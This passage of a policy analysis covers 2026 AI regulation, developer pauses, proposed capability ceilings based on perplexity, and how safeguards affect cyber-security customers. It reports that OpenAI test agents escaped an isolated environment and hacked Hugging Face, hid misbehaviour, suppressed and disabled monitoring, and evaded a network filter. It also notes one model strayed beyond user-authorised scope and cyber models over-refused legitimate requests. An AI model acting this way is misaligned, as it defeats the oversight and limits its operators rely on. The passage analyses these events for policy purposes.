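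The order's text places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, although press accounts, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often place them immediately before the later public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for 13 days, as Sol's partners did, the public would wait 43 days.

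An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even 30 days is long when OpenAI and Anthropic release new versions every couple of months. The early partners would also gain a head start over their competitors, which gives the government a say in who benefits commercially. On the other hand, the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations had little chance of an invitation from Anthropic in April.

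The administration finished the framework by 3 August and discussed it on 4 August with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

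Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the cyber tests would help a developer train a model to do well on them, or badly on purpose. But the government could publish the timetable, the right to appeal and the rules for choosing partners without revealing any test. A start-up planning a product around an upcoming model cannot find out from the government whether the model is under review or when the review will end.

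Companies that take part also run risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that officials may ask more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. Federal systems that hold these details for several companies would also be an attractive target for hackers.

### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

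State and European laws instead leave the developer to write its own safety policy, then require it to publish and follow that policy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it responds when a model reaches one. If a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

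SB 53 sets no capability ceiling, and a company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise to pause training is therefore enforceable only until the company withdraws it. Customers cannot sue under the law, so a business that had relied on a framework would have to wait for the attorney general to act if the developer released a model in breach of it.

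New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety policies and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Congress could override parts of both laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

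The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, regardless of their own policies. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they set their own criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. This is close to a legally enforced capability ceiling, though developers still largely choose where to set it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law provides.

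Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but a company that abandons all three breaks no law. A state could still accuse a company of deception, under laws that apply to any business, if the company falsely told the public that it was keeping its commitments.

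### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under such a law in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In July, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

His first main claim is that OpenAI deceived the public by promising safety and security while developing models that it knew ignored instructions, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other companies' systems. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, despite assuring people that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. His second main claim is that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is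 a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. One misleading web page might count as a single violation or as one for each Californian who read it. The order to change could matter more than the money, since it would let a court supervise how OpenAI tests its models.

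OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, to stronger safeguards, and to a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. But it is a weaker answer to the deception claim, which is about what OpenAI told the public about its own controls.

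The nuisance claim would reach further if it succeeded, because it does not depend on any promise. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court that agreed could hold a developer responsible for inadequate safeguards even if the developer had never published anything about safety.

### Does enforcement make promises vaguer?

The deception claim could give developers a reason to make vague promises. A state can check a statement that staff oversee every test, and sue if it is false, but it would struggle to disprove a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

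Policy changes so far give this theory only limited support. Anthropic largely withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, as the theory would predict. But the new policy made a pause depend partly on whether Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors, which suggests it worried more about competition than lawsuits. OpenAI replaced its fixed grades with a looser judgement in April 2025, before California had passed SB 53. The EU had already adopted its rules by then, but they did not yet apply.

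Anthropic's promises to the US government in June were also loose, although the government then had far more power over the company than SB 53 gives California. Anthropic offered "expanded early access" without saying how many days, and a "significant" amount of computing power without giving a figure. It did not promise to withhold a model if the government's tests went badly.

Other changes point the opposite way. In September 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI publicly gave Astra the highest cyber rating in its framework, even though that rating brought stricter duties. Anthropic made its human review rule stricter in November, but the rule mostly binds customers, so the change adds little to Anthropic's own legal risk. Developers seem more willing to be specific about what customers must do than about what they will do themselves, but that tendency predates these laws.

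A law can also limit vagueness directly. SB 53 requires a framework to describe thresholds and safeguards, so a company cannot satisfy it with a general statement of concern. How much detail is enough will probably remain unclear until the attorney general challenges a framework as too vague.

The suit may discourage companies from disclosing problems more than from making promises. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also uses nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the danger. A company that had studied the problem less, or kept its findings private, would have given him less evidence. SB 53 reduces the advantage of keeping quiet by requiring developers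 to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to publish research on how their safeguards fail.

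## 2026: from limits on release to proposed limits on capability

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its competitors were doing. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

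Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace. Its chief executive still held much the same view in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

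The commentator thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out, or why it would then stop. The old policy partly addressed this by requiring tests during training. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's lead, which outsiders can hardly measure when competitors keep their best models private. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so Anthropic could almost always argue that its lead was too small to require a pause.

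Voluntary pauses continued after Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, headlined its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in the autumn despite close competition.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

| Step in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
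| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | After two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got round a network filter during training | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | When OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards |
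| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The public release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident; a wish for better security and alignment | Pretraining, from November to January | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

In August, OpenAI paused only some of its reinforcement learning, the training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a capable agent. The September pause was much broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the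 summer. OpenAI later said that stopping had come at a "real competitive cost".

Exame (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) specified that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This is the year's clearest case of a test result keeping a finished model off the market. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, decided what counted as failure and judged seven weeks later that GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough to sell.

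Anthropic's delay came earlier in development, at pretraining. In this first and usually longest stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge body of data. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the parameters better against theft and improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour follows its developer's intentions. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, began moving more than 100 others, and restricted its most sensitive models to locked-down computing clusters.

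The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The significance of that number depends on how serious the issues were. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress by January.

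Some critics did not believe him. One, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a project was delayed for safety or is just behind schedule. The same page, which is openly hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company's October prospectus had already disclosed the postponement and said the reason was protection against theft. If so, Anthropic at least did not invent the security reason for Amodei's essay.

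Whether six weeks is a long time depends on how fast models improve. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had staff inside Anthropic, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the finding is right, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before. Safety researchers would also have only six weeks to keep up with changes that used to take twelve.

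### Models that never go on sale

Amodei also said in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, weeks after it began selling Fable 5.2. Such a pause still allows a company to build stronger models and use them itself. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than those on the market. People familiar with the companies' internal debates considered these models too dangerous to release.

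Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since it came from agents that OpenAI was still testing and that belonged to no customer. Spies can also steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it. Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers, but does little to stop the model from acting on its own or helping to build a stronger successor.

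Withholding a model may even widen the gap between what a developer can do and what everyone else knows about, because the developer can use the model for research while customers, competitors and most outside testers never see it. Anthropic has limited such internal use at least once, by postponing the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote that progress would still seem fast, but did not say how fast was too fast or how to measure the rate. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

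### Pachocki's common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on a level of capability and commit not to pass it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki 2026). His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before answering for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

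This capability ceiling would apply to the whole industry, whereas each company had set its own ceilings before. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date for it, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki also did not define the milestone.

Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and AI might find many of them quickly. AI would also help with monitoring, but he doubts that monitoring would improve fast enough. He attributes the acceleration OpenAI saw in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, so the danger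 he describes is mostly a forecast.

Pachocki wants the limits to rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well pretraining has gone. He thinks pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and later techniques draw it out. Developers already track perplexity during training, so a company could stop a run when the score reached an agreed value. By contrast, a company often has to build a model before it can test it for dangerous abilities.

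### How the score works

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take its logarithm, average the results and reverse the sign:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of that text. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss.

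Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.223 and −0.916, which add up to −3.219. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.805. The perplexity is about 2.24, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

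OpenAI published scores on a fixed sample of its internal code that it had kept out of the training data. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is standard, each one converts to a typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | New abilities, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
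| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Newest models | Below 0.8 | More than 44% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgrade during OpenAI's mathematics tests | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, which is not the proposed ceiling. He does not know what these abilities will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit.

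*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. OpenAI's chart also includes an unnamed internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which fits Axios's report two days later. thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this.

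### Four weaknesses that Pachocki admits

Mint's *Explained* lists Pachocki's own caveats. The first is that laboratories cannot easily compare scores, because they use different test texts, train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens and scores 0.8, while another splits it into 20 tokens and scores 1.0. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives 20, so the two models predicted the passage equally well, but the first would appear much closer to a common limit.

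This problem has a partial solution. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own sample, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, so it could compare the two results directly, and it placed its model close to the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. For laboratories with different tokens, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text. That would remove the difference in the example above, but laboratories would still need to agree on a test text, since OpenAI's internal code probably suits OpenAI's models better than most others.

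Developers normally want good benchmark scores, but a ceiling would also give those near the limit a reason to want worse ones. A developer could train its model on less material resembling the test while making it stronger in other ways. This would be harder if an outside body used a varied test text and kept it secret.

Pachocki's second caveat is that perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a less accurate model can even get a better score if it is confident enough. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 four times in a row would choose correctly every time and have a log-perplexity of 0.51. Another model might give the correct token 0.9 three times, then give it 0.3 and a wrong token 0.6. The second model makes one mistake but gets a better score,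 0.38.

Better predictors have still tended to be more capable across large models and long texts. The harder problem is that nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki concedes it was not obvious that a model at about 0.76 would solve open problems in mathematics. A limit at 0.70 might therefore come just before a dangerous ability, just after it or nowhere near one. That uncertainty could justify stopping early, but it leaves negotiators little basis for choosing a number.

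His third caveat, the most serious for a ceiling based on perplexity alone, is that the score measures only pretraining, while much of what makes a model useful or dangerous comes later. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a ceiling just beyond GPT-4, it might have permitted most of the improvements in GPT-5.2.

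A developer could likewise stop pretraining at a future limit and keep improving the same model through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's August pause covered that kind of training, but a limit on perplexity would not. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with "other measurements". Tests of finished models are the obvious candidates, but the developer would again have to build a model before learning what it can do.

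The last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach 0. As models approach the minimum, the same improvement in score should reflect a larger gain in intelligence. If the minimum were 0.6, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove about 5 per cent of the avoidable error, but one from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20 per cent. Evenly spaced limits would then permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

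Even people who doubt that perplexity is the right basis for limits have mostly welcomed the figures. One METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, considered perplexity a better guide than computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would not capture those gains, but perplexity would reflect them if they came from better pretraining. The researcher was not sure, however, that this was enough for setting limits.

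### Two plans on the same day

On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a broader plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people's capabilities grew. Before passing a limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

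Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a system perfectly aligned with human values if they could no longer understand it. Developers could lift most earlier capability ceilings by making the model safe enough, but if Altman and Brockman are right, people might have reason to hold back a model that had passed every alignment test. Someone who thinks an aligned system would accept correction has less reason to want such a limit. The disagreement is partly about whether people who cannot follow a system's reasoning could know that it was aligned.

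In the near future, the proposal's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The measure would be perplexity combined with other evaluations. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But the score includes no measure of human ability, so a log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's code cannot show how far a model exceeds a person, or whether that person could supervise it.

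Altman and Brockman give no number for the first limit. They also name no one to verify compliance and propose no penalty for breaking the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but as things stand, OpenAI itself would decide whether it faced that choice.

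Amodei wants federal law to do the deciding. His five principles, set out in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would apply only to frontier developers:

- They would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
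- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- An expert agency would set capability thresholds, and a model could not pass them without matching improvements in safety.

The last principle resembles Pachocki's ceiling, except that a public body would choose the thresholds and enforce them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but gives no threshold values. He calls self-regulation insufficient because one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

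Amodei's waiting period is the most concrete part of either plan. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then does the same. He accepts that AI can help human researchers but objects to a loop with no people in it. For an initial 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to help develop the next frontier model, except for safety work. People would have that time to study the new model, and an agency could extend the period.

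Suppose each new generation takes 120 days of research, none of which can begin without help from the previous generation. A wait of 60 days would lengthen the cycle by half, and a wait of 90 days by three-quarters. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, which would add about 12 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

Anthropic's version is therefore a modest limit. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The exemption for safety work could also be hard to police. For example, a model that repairs faults in training software may make the next model both safer and more capable.

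Eva Terry writes in National Review that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Officials' handling of Fable 5 in June gives that objection some force. Le Pogam also fears that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's proposed exemption for smaller companies partly answers this second objection, but a small company that succeeded would eventually come under the rules too.

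thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that audits would have teeth. Companies can write risk assessments that satisfy a law without revealing much, and he points out that Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He thinks that the embedded evaluators are useful, but that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

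### Checking compliance, and the rival that refuses

An inspector verifying a ceiling based on perplexity would need an agreed test text and access to the model as it stood after pretraining, and could then calculate the score fairly easily. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because the test text is the company's private code. An evaluator working inside a company could run the test without taking the model or the text away, so Amodei's plan could provide the inspectors that OpenAI's plan lacks.

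Inspectors would find it harder to verify that the company had shown them its best model. Axios's report suggests that the most capable models are not on sale, and a company could leave an internal model off the list. Inspectors would therefore need records of large training runs and of how the company used its computers, as well as test scores. They would also have to check later training, since a model could comply on the first day and be much stronger a month later.

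The companies are closer to agreeing on how to measure capability than on how to enforce limits. Suleyman committed Microsoft to sharing its progress on a common test. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability. Anthropic has not published equivalent scores, and thezvi points out that restrictions following its stock market listing may make this difficult before 14 December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

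If a major developer declined, the others would face the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise in February. A company three months ahead of a rival that keeps working can stop for six weeks and keep half its lead. If it stops for three months, it loses the whole lead, and the more reckless developer sets the pace. OpenAI similarly complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Companies could make their commitments conditional on others joining, but each could then wait for someone else to sign first.

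Spending commitments add to the pressure. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Idle computers would still cost money during a pause. Anthropic could use some of them for safety research or to serve customers, so a short delay need not waste them, but a ceiling lasting years would be much harder to justify to shareholders.

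A law would bind every frontier developer in the United States, including those that had refused to sign any voluntary commitment, but not Chinese developers. Amodei would keep restricting exports of advanced chips, limit China's remote access to data centres and seek cooperation on safety at the same time. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. If the lead is smaller than thezvi thinks, a long American pause could leave the strongest models with developers that had accepted no limit.

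Congress may be more receptive after the Democrats' midterm victories, but President Trump still opposes broad restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining, and no law or agreement with its competitors yet gives anyone else a say.

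## What the limits change for customers

Anthropic's customers have no say in that decision either, although it will affect when they get the next Claude model. Delay is one of five effects that voluntary limits can have on customers. A developer may also refuse them access, its safeguards may make answers worse or less predictable, and its conditions may take time and money to meet. Some customers may switch to another model as a result. All five effects are hard to measure for 2026 because prices, computing shortages and government action affected the same customers in the same months.

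### Delay

Delays are the easiest effect to put a number on, because developers announce their releases.

| What customers waited for | Length of the wait | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A public model in the class of Mythos Preview | 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June | Anthropic |
| The return of Fable 5 | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July | US government |
| Public release of GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | US government |
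| A successor to GPT-6 Astra, planned for October | 17 to 47 days, until 17 November | OpenAI |
| A chance to apply for Mythos for professional biology | About five months, from June to November | Anthropic |

The developers' own limits mostly delayed customers' access for longer than the government did. But the suspension of Fable 5 probably did more damage per day, because businesses had already built on that model, while few had built anything on Mythos Preview.

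Caution accounts for only part of the 63 days that customers waited. Mythos Preview cost far more than Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic was still short of computing capacity in June. If it had opened Mythos Preview to everyone in April, many customers would still have had to wait for computing capacity or a lower price.

Developers do not seem to have lost much business because of short waits. According to Financial Times figures summarised by Willison (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35 per cent that quarter by late August, helped by the release of GPT-5.6 in July. These figures do not measure customers' losses, however. If a start-up had to postpone its own launch by two weeks, OpenAI's accounts would record only that it started paying in July.

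### Exclusion

Some people have easily joined Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Max Justicz, co-founder of the start-up Charge Robotics, looks for security flaws as a hobby. He joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, according to Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* Justicz gave GPT-5.6 Sol code in which he had once found a bug, and asked it to find others at least as bad. Within two hours it found a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, has since patched the flaw.

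In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant with better credentials, a security researcher at a large company, says OpenAI turned them down as an individual even though its identity-checking contractor had approved their documents. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person at once. This is one unverified account, and the researcher suspected a bug, but OpenAI gave applicants no way to find out whether a bug was to blame. In August it allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff could neither overrule a result nor explain it.

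Fernholz reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. That figure does not show how many applicants OpenAI has turned away, since many defenders outside the program may never have applied.

How much customers lose by not having access to a restricted model depends on the work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red customers can use, with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging how severe new flaws were, but it did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol with Blue access did best on a harder exploit test that limited each model to 300 turns.

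A firm that mainly reviews code may therefore lose little by not having GPT-5.6-Cyber. A penetration tester loses much more, because Sol refuses nearly all requests for advanced attacks. OpenAI ran these tests itself while launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it had no obvious reason to publish results that made the new model look worse.

Customers outside the United States have also waited longer for access. Anthropic's overseas Glasswing partners were the last to regain Mythos 5 in the summer, a delay caused by the US government. In September, Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to US organisations, though it is less clear who was responsible for that.

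OpenAI has given its cyber models to several public bodies abroad. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Some of this work helps companies that don't have access to the models. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik's fixes protect anyone who installs them. But a private company in Warsaw without access still can't use the models to check its own code.

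### Weaker and less predictable answers

Developers sell the same model with and without safeguards, so it is possible to isolate the limits' effect on customers. The best measurement is the gap between Fable and Mythos on public tests, which was about five points in programming and less than one in science. OpenAI also concedes that the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol can block legitimate defensive work.

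Approval does not always solve the problem. Daybreak Blue removes those filters but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. On OpenAI's test of advanced attack requests, Blue access therefore made almost no difference. (The test does not measure how much Blue helps with routine defence, which is its main purpose.)

Even customers with the most permissive model have met many refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders from May, completed 57.3 per cent of the same requests. Researchers complained, and OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. In a quotation OpenAI chose for its launch announcement, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early user, said the new model had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional attempts. He credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals,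 so the limit explains only part of the difference.

Justicz complained to Fernholz that OpenAI seemed to have recently "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. He may have switched to one of OpenAI's latest models, on which Blue approval alone does not reduce refusals, or OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards on the older models. Justicz could test this by repeating his original requests on GPT-5.6 Sol.

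If OpenAI did tighten Blue, his own experience shows why it might have. Anyone with a driving licence could have used the tier to look for the same flaw and told no one about it.

Customers may also not know which model has answered them. In February, OpenAI began diverting suspicious requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex to another model. At first, only a test version of its command-line coding tool told users when their requests were diverted, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect a "very small portion" of traffic, but it initially applied many of the checks to whole accounts, so a developer whose account looked suspicious could lose access to the model for harmless work too. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

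### The cost of compliance

Justicz needed little more than a photo to comply with OpenAI's rules, but he spent about $5,000 on model subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits. Individuals now also need the physical security key. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gave existing users until 1 October to meet this requirement.

A key is cheap, but researchers who give up control of confidential data may lose clients. KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026) reported that in late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users it would train its models on their Blue sessions in personal accounts from 29 November, even if they had switched training off. To join Daybreak, these users had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which automatically switches training off, so OpenAI was overriding a protection that it had itself required.

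OpenAI said it wanted the data to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse. That is plausible, since a classifier needs examples of legitimate security work to learn not to block it. But security researchers objected because their sessions can contain unpatched flaws, often in code a client has shown them in confidence. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have no right to let OpenAI train on that code.

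OpenAI then sent a second email promising a separate way to opt out, according to a Runtime Wire report cited by KIberblick. OpenAI said it would give details shortly before the 29th, and it kept the right to use sessions flagged in a safety review for safety purposes. The promise addresses the main complaint, but researchers now have to find and use a setting to get a protection they used to have by default. Business and enterprise accounts were exempt from the start.

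The first email also announced the end of individuals' access to Daybreak Blue through the API from 20 November. Their keys would still work, but the usual refusals would return, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). Individuals could still use Blue in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by signing in with ChatGPT. Those who had built Blue into their own software would need a business account.

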